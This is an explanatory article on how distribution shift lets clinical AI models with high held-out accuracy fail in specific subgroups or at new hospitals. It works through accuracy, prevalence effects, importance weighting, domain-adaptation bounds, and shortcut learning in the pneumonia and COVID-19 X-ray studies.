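# Distribution shift in clinical AI: how a high accuracy figure can hide clustered failures

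## What a held-out accuracy figure measures

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient when someone has to make a decision. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a reference page by the US government's office for health information technology, lists order sets, reminders, guidelines and diagnostic aids as examples. Many of these tools only apply written rules. Others contain a predictive model, which is a program that developers fitted to past patients' records or images and that turns a new patient's data into a label or a risk score.

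One record-based example is the sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model estimates each patient's risk of it from the record, and the software warns staff when the estimate is high. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch this alert off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had led to spurious warnings. An image-based example is a deep-learning model by Badgeley and colleagues that estimates from an X-ray whether the hip is fractured.

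Such models are now common in hospitals. According to ONC's analysis of an American Hospital Association survey, 71 percent of US non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into their record system in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Of the hospitals that used it, 80 percent had models from their record vendor, so a hospital often runs a model that was developed elsewhere, usually on other hospitals' patients. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5 percent of those authorised from 2023 on. The count somewhat understates how much clinical AI exists, because US law exempts certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device (FDA, *Clinical Decision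 Support Software*, 2026).

ONC reports that 82 percent of hospitals using predictive AI said in the American Hospital Association's survey that they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. How useful such an evaluation is depends on whose data it used.

### Training data and held-out data

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes how developers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters. They use a second set during training to monitor progress and catch overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training cases and does badly on new ones. They leave the held-out set untouched until the model is finished, then report its performance on that set in the publication or sales brochure. If developers keep going back to the held-out set while they adjust the model,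 the reported figure will be too high.

"Validation" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers call the second set the "validation set", while in medicine validation means testing the finished model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the medical sense. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same population as the development data, for example on a held-out set. External validation uses data from somewhere else; Van Calster and colleagues also include data from a later period or a different care setting. Local validation is the special case in which a hospital tests the model on its own patients.

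A held-out accuracy figure is an estimate from a sample. Suppose a model is right on 940 of 1,000 held-out patients picked at random from the developers' pool. Its true accuracy in that pool probably lies between 92.5 and 95.5 percent. With 100,000 held-out patients, the range would shrink to a fraction of a point. But the range reflects only the chance involved in picking patients from the pool. It doesn't account for differences between that pool and another hospital's patients, and adding more held-out cases from the same source won't change that. Classical machine-learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*), and splitting one pool at random ensures that they do.

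The split also puts every peculiarity of the source in both the training and the held-out data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues write in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that the hip-fracture model relied heavily on the scanner's make and model and on the date of the X-ray order, although its only input was the image. Its performance dropped significantly once researchers matched patients on those variables. The scanner's model is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The shortcut still works on held-out images from the same source, so it raises the score.

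### The basic measures

Take an invented sepsis alert and 1,000 held-out patients, of whom 100 have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89 percent. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who get an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47 percent.

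A program that never raised an alert would be 90 percent accurate on these patients, one percentage point better than the model. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms, which are almost never equally bad in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call it an "improper" measure at most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can have a higher expected accuracy than a model with the right ones.

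The table depends on a threshold, the risk score above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms. Where to set the threshold is a medical question. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery, Van Calster and colleagues cite a common threshold of 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each operation on a woman with cancer.

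AUC, also written AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The 1,000 patients above form 90,000 such pairs (100 times 900), and an AUC of 0.91 would mean that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 81,900 of them. A useless model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in Van Calster and colleagues' test data of 894 women. They note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but following the model would then mean advising against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

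Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a group of patients a risk of 20 percent, about one in five of them should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Published claims of "high accuracy" may be based on any of these measures, which change in different ways when the patient population changes.

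### Three types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed and tested on and the patients it is used on. Some writers use the term only for differences that make the model perform worse. The letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, for example, defines dataset shift as occurring when a system underperforms because of the mismatch. It seems better to separate the difference from its effect on performance, since many differences are harmless and it is useful to know which.

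Guan and colleagues sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes, where X is the model's input (the image, the laboratory values) and Y is the outcome it predicts.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of input to outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a model developed on elderly patients might be used on a younger group to whom the same diagnostic logic applies. A model that has captured the relation correctly stays correct for each patient, but its average accuracy may still change because the new group may contain more hard cases. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that P(Y|X) stay the same, because some unmeasured factor may well alter both the inputs and the outcome. This broader definition probably describes hospitals better, but it no longer clearly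 separates a change in the mix of patients from a change in what the same findings mean.

In prevalence shift, the share of patients who have the condition, P(Y), changes, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. This happens in an outbreak, or when the invented alert is moved to a ward where 2 percent of patients have sepsis instead of 10. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, 1,000 patients there yield 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so the positive predictive value falls from 47 to 14 percent. Accuracy rises slightly, from 89 to 89.8 percent, and AUC does not change. Calibration also suffers. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital with a 10 percent sepsis rate, which may underpredict risk at one where the rate is 20 percent. Prevalence shift is the easiest of the three types to repair, because anyone who knows the new prevalence can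 correct for it mathematically.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), where the same input comes to predict a different outcome because practice, disease or a definition has changed. At Michigan in 2020, the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis changed because many feverish patients now had a virus. In another form of concept shift, two centres label the same image differently. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to this other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

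Real cases rarely fit one type of shift. The letter describes the Michigan episode as a change both in patients' characteristics and in what a fever meant. A new scanner is also hard to classify, because the anatomy stays the same and only the image changes. Castro and colleagues give this its own name, acquisition shift.

The severity of a shift also depends on support, the range of cases that the training data contain. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of younger men, and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The training set includes a few older men but no scans from the weaker machines, so those scans lie outside the support. The training data don't constrain how the model handles them. It may do well, but accuracy on held-out cases from the original data can't show whether it will.

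A subgroup is a set of patients who share a feature, whether or not the data record it, such as women over 80, patients with a chest drain or patients imaged on the portable machine. Clustered failures are errors concentrated in one subgroup, place or period. Sixty errors in 1,000 patients give the same accuracy whether they are spread across the hospital or all occur on one ward. Clusters can also occur within the held-out data, and they are harder to find when the subgroup has no label, a problem called hidden stratification.

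### What changes at a deployment boundary

A deployment boundary is the point where a model moves to a hospital, device, population, period or use that its data did not cover. The letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues includes a checklist of what tends to change there, and most of the figures below come from studies collected in its supplement.

- The hospital or care setting. Norgeot and colleagues built a model on a university hospital's data to predict the course of rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUC was 0.91, and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.
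- Scanners and laboratory tests. Older troponin tests came back positive almost only after a heart attack, whereas the newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in a variety of conditions, so "troponin positive" in the record no longer means what it did.
- The patient mix, which can change without the model going anywhere. An urban hospital that buys rural primary care practices acquires their patients.
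- The period. Treatments improve, seasons turn and new diseases arrive. Pate and colleagues found that predictions of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated over time, a change best explained by the spread of statins.
- Documentation. When US insurers and hospitals moved from the ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, one diagnostic category in six jumped or fell in prevalence by more than 20 percent at once. New sepsis codes and payment categories had an even larger effect: recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, practically overnight.
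- What staff do, before the model runs and after. Agniel and colleagues found that for up to 86 percent of laboratory tests the timing of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result, so a new ordering routine can change the scores of patients who are no sicker. After the output appears, staff may lean on it too much. Some studies of computer-aided mammography found that radiologists did worse with the software than without it.

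Several of these would not show up in any comparison of patients' ages and diagnoses. The coding changes in particular alter the record while the patients stay the same.

### What each kind of study can show

Mathematical work on distribution shift can show what could happen to a model under stated assumptions and how large the damage could be, but not how often those assumptions hold in hospitals. In transfer experiments, researchers run a trained model on stored data from another hospital and measure the drop in performance directly, but hospitals differ in so many ways that the cause is often a guess. Subgroup audits show where the errors occur, provided that the data include the feature that defines the subgroup and the subgroup has enough patients for a stable estimate.

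Validations of an alert in a hospital that uses it come closest to measuring what a clinician wants to know, but each covers one tool in one place. In these validations, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if staff act on it and the patient never deteriorates. Using stored data from before the tool's arrival avoids this problem, as does running the model silently first, with its output hidden from clinicians. Studies over time follow a model in the same hospital for years, so they can separate the effects of ageing from those of a change of place. Most testing of language models has used exam questions, which are even less like work on a ward because the relevant facts have already been picked out.

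## How an average of 94 percent can hide a failing group

A model's accuracy over a whole test set is a weighted average. Divide the patients into groups that don't overlap, multiply each group's share of the patients by the model's accuracy in that group, and the products add up to the overall figure:

overall accuracy = (share of group 1 × accuracy in group 1) + (share of group 2 × accuracy in group 2) + …

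Suppose a model classifies 10,000 held-out patients. It is right for 96 percent of 9,500 of them, with 9,120 correct results and 380 errors. The other 500 have something in common, say a chest drain, and the model is right for only 56 percent of them, little better than a coin toss, with 280 correct results and 220 errors. Overall accuracy is still 94 percent, or 9,400 of 10,000, but the group of 500 accounts for 220 of the 600 errors despite being only 5 percent of the patients.

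A model with an average accuracy of 94 percent is wrong about 6 percent of patients, so it could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 6 percent of patients or less. The lowest possible accuracy rises with the group's size, from 40 percent for a group that makes up 10 percent of patients to 88 percent for one that makes up half.

If the same model is used in a surgical unit where 30 percent of patients have a chest drain, its accuracy there is 0.70 × 96 plus 0.30 × 56, or 84 percent. The model is as accurate as before for each kind of patient, but its overall accuracy is ten points lower because the mix of patients is different. This is covariate shift in its simplest form. If the model had been right for 94 percent of both groups, changing the mix would not have changed its overall accuracy.

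AUC can hide a small group's failures even more than accuracy can, because it averages over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If a group contains 5 percent of the sick patients and 5 percent of the healthy ones, only one pair in 400 is entirely within the group. If the model ranked patients within the group at random, the group's AUC would be 0.5 instead of 0.9, but those pairs would lower the overall AUC by only about 0.001.

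Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and it was right for 87 percent of 22,281 test images. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 clusters of similar cases, where accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent. In the worst cluster, the model labelled almost every image positive, partly because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the clusters. Another cluster, in which men with a high body mass index were common, is perhaps more worrying. Accuracy there was 89 percent, slightly above the average, yet the model found only about one in ten of the enlarged hearts (interval 0 to 20 percent). Few patients in that cluster had the condition, so missing most of them lowered accuracy very little.

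### How the same accuracy can mean different things at different prevalences

Having or not having the disease also divides patients into two groups. A model's accuracy among the sick is its sensitivity and its accuracy among the healthy is its specificity, so the formula becomes:

overall accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

If sensitivity and specificity are both 94 percent, accuracy is 94 percent at every prevalence. The positive predictive value still falls with prevalence, as it did when the invented sepsis alert moved to another ward. For 10,000 patients the numbers are:

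| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,700 | 300 | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 940 | 540 | 94% | 64% |
| 1% | 94 | 594 | 94% | 14% |

At a prevalence of 10 percent, about two in three alerts are correct. At 1 percent, the advertised accuracy would still be true, but there are six false alerts for every correct one.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) designed a competition, RARE25, around this problem and describe it in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that occasionally leads to cancer, so patients have regular endoscopies. Their test set held 3,232 images with early neoplasia (cancerous or precancerous tissue) and 23,176 without, a ratio of about one to seven. The organisers scored the entries at one to 100, which is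 closer to what an endoscopist sees, by repeatedly drawing small samples of the neoplasia images.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on the ratio of positive to negative images. A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 94 percent would have a positive predictive value of 68 percent on the full collection, but 13 percent at a ratio of one to 100. For half its alerts to be correct at that ratio, it would need a specificity of 99.1 percent. Eleven teams took part, and several of their programs separated the two kinds of image well, but most of them still had a low positive predictive value.

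The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one place to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, argue that they rarely are, and their view seems safer for models that move between hospitals and clinics. Most diseases vary in severity, and a test is most often wrong about people near the line between having the disease and not having it. Sensitivity is therefore an average over mild and severe cases. If a model finds 98 percent of severe cases and 70 percent of mild ones, its sensitivity is about 92 percent at a hospital where four in five cases are severe and about 76 percent at a clinic where one in five is.

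Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an invented test for bacterial infection in a general practice where 10 percent of the patients with symptoms have one. In their example, one study compared clear hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent, which implies that 78 percent of positive results in the practice would be correct. A second study used the general population and found a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, which implies that only half would be correct. Both calculations use the right prevalence, so correcting for prevalence, the standard remedy for prevalence shift, may well solve only part of the problem. The size of the effect varies in practice. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

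### Reweighting the held-out patients

A hospital that knows how its patients differ from the held-out ones can correct the accuracy figure without any outcomes of its own. The method is importance weighting. Each held-out patient with inputs x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old(x) is the frequency of such patients in the held-out data and p_new(x) is their frequency at the new hospital. The estimate of the new accuracy is the weighted share of correct results:

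estimated accuracy = (1/n) × [w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ]

where c is 1 if the model was right about the patient and 0 if it was wrong. In the surgical unit, patients with a chest drain go from 5 to 30 percent, so each of them has a weight of 6. The others go from 95 to 70 percent and have a weight of about 0.74. The 280 correct results for patients with a drain now count as 1,680, and the 9,120 others count as 6,720. That adds up to 8,400 out of 10,000, or 84 percent, which is the right answer.

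In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) set out two conditions for estimating accuracy at a new hospital by reweighting held-out patients from the old one. The relationship between inputs and outcome must be the same at both hospitals. There must also be sufficient support, meaning that every kind of patient at the new hospital appears in the old data with at least some minimum frequency. If a kind of patient is missing from the old data, the formula divides by zero because there are no held-out patients to weight.

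Suppose that 10 percent of a new clinic's patients belong to a group absent from both the training and the held-out data, such as children at a clinic whose model comes from an adult hospital. The model is still 94 percent accurate for the other 90 percent of patients, who contribute 84.6 percentage points to the clinic's overall accuracy. The children contribute between 0 and 10 points. The overall accuracy is therefore between 84.6 and 94.6 percent, and we can't tell from the held-out figure where in that range it falls. The range is always as wide as the missing group's share of patients.

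The bottom of that range is possible in principle, even though guessing would get some of the children right. Johansson and colleagues construct an abstract case in which a model goes from perfect to always wrong. A clinical version would have two blood values, A and B, and a disease that patients have exactly when B is high. At the old hospital, A is low whenever B is high, and high whenever B is low. A model that classifies patients with a high B as ill is right about everyone there, and so is a model that classifies patients with a low A as ill. At the new clinic, A and B rise and fall together, so the first model is still right about everyone, but the second is wrong about everyone. The new patients' blood values would show that the combination is new, but not which model still works.

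A shortcut can serve as A. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that training can produce a model that relies on a shortcut even when the real signs fully determine the label. The cause isn't necessarily too little data, either. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model with the lowest possible average error on its own population, and a nearly perfect score there, can still fail on another.

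The weighted estimate is also unreliable when the held-out data contain few patients of a kind that is common at the new hospital. If ten held-out patients stand in for 30 percent of the new hospital's patients, each has a weight of 300, and a right or wrong prediction for any one of them moves the estimate by three percentage points. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single case can similarly dominate when researchers use the weights to train a model. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise in which the weights are raised to a power below one. With a power of one half, a weight of 300 becomes about 17. The estimate then fluctuates less but corrects for only part of the shift.

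In the chest drain example, one recorded feature defines the groups. With a whole image or a record of several hundred values, hardly any two patients have the same inputs, so nobody can count how common each kind of patient is. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under shift, describes a common method of training a second classifier to distinguish old patients from new ones and deriving the weights from its output. The paper lists gaps in support as one of the two main obstacles. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) calls overlap between the two populations a very strong assumption when there are many variables. For most image models it is probably safest to assume that some of the new hospital's cases have no counterpart in the old data.

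### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Another approach is to put a limit on how high the error at the new hospital can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a limit for models that give a yes-or-no answer:

error at the new hospital ≤ error at the old hospital + ½d + λ

(A further term, left out here, allows for chance in estimating d and shrinks as the samples grow.)

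The divergence d measures how far apart the two patient populations are for models of this type. Two such models may disagree more often about patients at one hospital than at the other. Half of d is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates for any pair of models. Estimating d requires patients' inputs but not their outcomes. In practice, researchers train a classifier to recognise which hospital a patient comes from. If the best such classifier is right for 55 percent of the patients from each hospital, half of d is about 10 percentage points. If it is right for 90 percent, half of d is 80 points.

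The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, at the old hospital plus the new one, that any single model of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no such model works well at both hospitals, perhaps because they define sepsis differently, and training on the old hospital's data can't be expected to produce a good model for the new one. Calculating λ requires patient outcomes from the new hospital, which are missing. Anyone who had them could measure the model's accuracy there directly.

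For the model with 6 percent error and a divergence term of 10 points, the error at the new hospital is at most 18 percent if λ is 2 points and at most 56 percent if λ is 40 points. The unlabelled data can't show which of these cases applies. With a divergence term of 80 points, the limit is useless whatever λ is. A large divergence also doesn't mean that the model will do badly, because this is only an upper limit.

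A cleverer method could not do without λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can guarantee success without outcomes from the new population, even if the populations look alike and the relation of input to outcome stays the same. One of its examples is like a laboratory scale on which every patient at the old hospital has an odd value and is healthy, while every patient at the new one has an even value and is ill. Any model that uses a single cut-off divides the two populations almost identically, so the divergence is tiny. No value occurs at both hospitals, so the relation of value to outcome is unchanged. Yet a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right about every patient at the old hospital and wrong about every patient at the new one.

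No real disease alternates like this, and the theorems are about worst cases. They don't account for what a doctor may know, such as that risk rises smoothly with a laboratory value. Still, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* finds that impractically large samples are needed even under very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of problems with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting to correct for the shift greatly improves the model in one case and ruins it in the other.

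Some developers try to reduce the divergence by training a model to ignore whatever distinguishes the hospitals. Johansson and colleagues point out that this may remove information that the prediction needs. When it does, the measurable terms of the bound improve while λ grows unobserved.

### Why small groups escape the test set

Outcomes from the hospital's own patients avoid these problems if each group has enough patients. Suppose the test data include 20 patients from one group and the model is right about all 20. If its true error rate for that group were 14 percent, it would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). By the usual 95 percent standard, a perfect score on 20 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 percent, more than twice the 6 percent average error rate of a model with 94 percent accuracy.

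Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule to surgeons who report no complications. If none of n patients had a complication, the upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n, if n is greater than 30. To rule out an error rate above 1 percent in one group of patients, a hospital therefore needs about 300 patients from that group without a single error.

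Only sick patients count toward sensitivity. If 10 percent of a group have the disease, the test set needs 200 members of the group to include 20 sick ones, and a model that finds all 20 could still miss one in seven in the long run. The test set for the mortality model in *One Size Fits None* (2025) had 3,099 patients, 359 of whom died. A group that made up 5 percent of those patients and died at the average rate would account for about 18 deaths. The confidence intervals for many of the paper's smaller subgroups are correspondingly wide.

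The standard formula for a confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors (a Wald interval), is unreliable in small groups. If a model makes no errors in 20 cases, the formula gives an error rate between 0 and 0 percent. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 95 percent intervals of this type contained the true value 91.4 percent of the time in groups of 10 patients and 95.6 percent in groups of 200.

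Very rare groups may be missing from the test set. If one patient in a thousand belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them 37 percent of the time.

Small groups also produce false alarms. If an auditor divides a test set into 50 groups of 20 patients, and the model's true accuracy is 94 percent in every group, one or two groups will probably show an accuracy of 80 percent or less by chance alone. A bad result in a small group is a reason to collect more cases of that kind, but it doesn't establish that the model fails there.

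### When clustered errors do more harm

If every error does the same damage and the damage simply adds up, clustering does not change the total harm. It increases the harm only when at least one of those conditions fails, which often happens in hospitals.

If a model misses 6 percent of cases at random and the hospital tests everyone again a year later, the model will miss only 0.36 percent of cases both times. But if something permanent causes the misses, such as a pacemaker, the second test will miss the same patients again. A second model may not help either if it was trained on similar data.

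Clustered errors can also lead staff to trust a model too much or too little. A clinician who has read that a model is 94 percent accurate will probably trust its results equally for every patient. That is reasonable when errors are scattered, but for patients with a chest drain, the results are right only about half the time. On a ward where most of the false alarms occur, staff may start to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones. If the failing group already gets worse care than others, the model adds to that disadvantage.

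Other clusters are fairly harmless. False alarms matter less among patients who would have had the follow-up scan anyway. Errors may also do less harm when clinicians already distrust that type of result. Bissoto and colleagues note that radiologists prefer back-to-front X-rays for judging heart size, because front-to-back X-rays magnify the heart. A radiologist who knows this will be wary of a model's result from a front-to-back image.

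Clustered errors are also easier to repair once someone has found them. If a doctor double-checks all 500 patients with a chest drain in the first example and corrects every mistake, 220 of the 600 errors disappear. Double-checking 500 patients chosen at random would remove about 30. Bissoto and colleagues report, as a proof of concept, that the clusters their algorithm found could also help reduce the model's bias. How long a failing group stays unknown depends partly on how quickly outcomes come in.

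## Tests of image models at hospitals and clinics they were not trained on

Transfer experiments directly measure a model's error at a second hospital, because the stored images from that hospital already have diagnoses. The bounds in the previous section could only limit this error. Each result applies to one model and one pair of hospitals, and may not hold for other pairs.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested whether deep-learning models for radiology work on another hospital's images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All three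 used the same design, a convolutional neural network, which detects small local patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Held-out images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models both did clearly worse on patients from the other hospital. On Indiana patients, their AUCs were only slightly lower than at their own hospitals, and the difference could be due to chance. The Indiana collection had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the NIH model's true AUC there could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81. The model with the best held-out score had the largest drop in AUC, 0.116.

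That best score is also odd because it is higher than the combined model's score on the images from either source alone. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled held-out images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

This happened because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. In about 73 percent of the sick-healthy pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. In about 25 percent, both come from the same hospital. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, would get all of the 73 percent right and half of the 25 percent right by chance. Its AUC would be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program. The combined model's figures imply that it ranked about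 98 percent of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, far more than within either hospital.

### How a network learns a shortcut

The network in this study had almost seven million adjustable numbers. After each batch of images, the training program calculates how wrong the predictions were and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure does not distinguish a sign of disease from any other pattern that reduces the error.

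About 10 percent of the pooled X-rays were positive for pneumonia. A network that has learned nothing useful from the images can do no better than give every patient a risk of 10 percent. Once it can tell the two hospitals apart, it can give Mount Sinai patients 34 percent and NIH patients 1 percent, which is a large improvement without detecting any pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital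 with at least 95 percent certainty. They suspect the network picked up subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes or compresses its images. Pneumonia can be much harder to detect than the source hospital, especially since the researchers had shrunk every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels.

A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut to predict disease also scores well on held-out images, because they come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, with the same difference in prevalence. The second set of images that developers use to catch overfitting doesn't reveal the shortcut either. It shows when a network has memorised individual patients, but the features that identify a hospital appear in all of its images, including those in the second set.

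All the Indiana patients come from the same source, so the difference between NIH and Mount Sinai no longer helps the network. Only what it has learned about lungs is still useful, and applying the old clues to images that fit neither hospital may add some noise.

The combined model's figures are suggestive, but the three sources also differed in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5 percent.

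| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal across the training hospitals, the held-out score predicted the score in Indiana well. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the held-out score rose, but the score in Indiana did not improve. This is strong evidence that the link between hospital and disease inflated the held-out score.

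The experiment is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the model worse for Indiana's patients. The AUC there was 0.732 (interval 0.645 to 0.819) in the balanced case and 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) in the most extreme one, but the intervals overlap. In the main experiment, the combined model had the highest Indiana AUC of the three, although those intervals also overlap. Training on data from two hospitals may well have helped the model while making its held-out score a much less reliable guide to performance elsewhere.

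That score would still have badly misled a buyer who relied on it. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the model caught about 95 percent of the pneumonias, as a screening program might. At that setting, the combined model correctly cleared 71 percent of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled held-out images, but 23 percent of those in Indiana.

Training and using a model within one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network was tested on 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai and correctly identified whether each came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the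 wards (41.1 percent, compared with 32.8 percent in the emergency department), so a model could improve its pneumonia predictions by detecting which machine took the image. A new machine in the emergency department would then be enough to change the model's results.

### COVID-19 X-rays and shortcuts that survive a move

The hospital was a clue to the diagnosis in the pneumonia study, but in many of the first datasets for detecting COVID-19, the source of an X-ray revealed the diagnosis every time. Developers needed positive X-rays quickly, so they took them from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites. They took negative ones from an older archive. A model could therefore separate positive from negative X-rays without error by using any consistent difference between the two sources.

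DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays from the public collection and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also built a second dataset that looked much better because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. Models trained on the first and second datasets had average AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992, respectively, on held-out images from the same source, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset (Figure 1). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

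Surprisingly, the Spanish dataset was hardly any better. Its negative images came from a single hospital, and its positive images came from several hospitals in the same system over a different period. The network could apparently exploit even these differences.

A drop in AUC alone does not prove that a model uses shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler networks, which some researchers had expected to be less prone to shortcuts, showed the same drop. They also tested for a form of concept shift. The images from scientific papers probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, while the labels on the Spanish images came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The drop persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

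They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, because heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions had highlighted those markers. The predicted chance that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted chance of COVID-19. These are single examples, but unlike a heatmap, they show directly that a medically meaningless change can alter the prediction.

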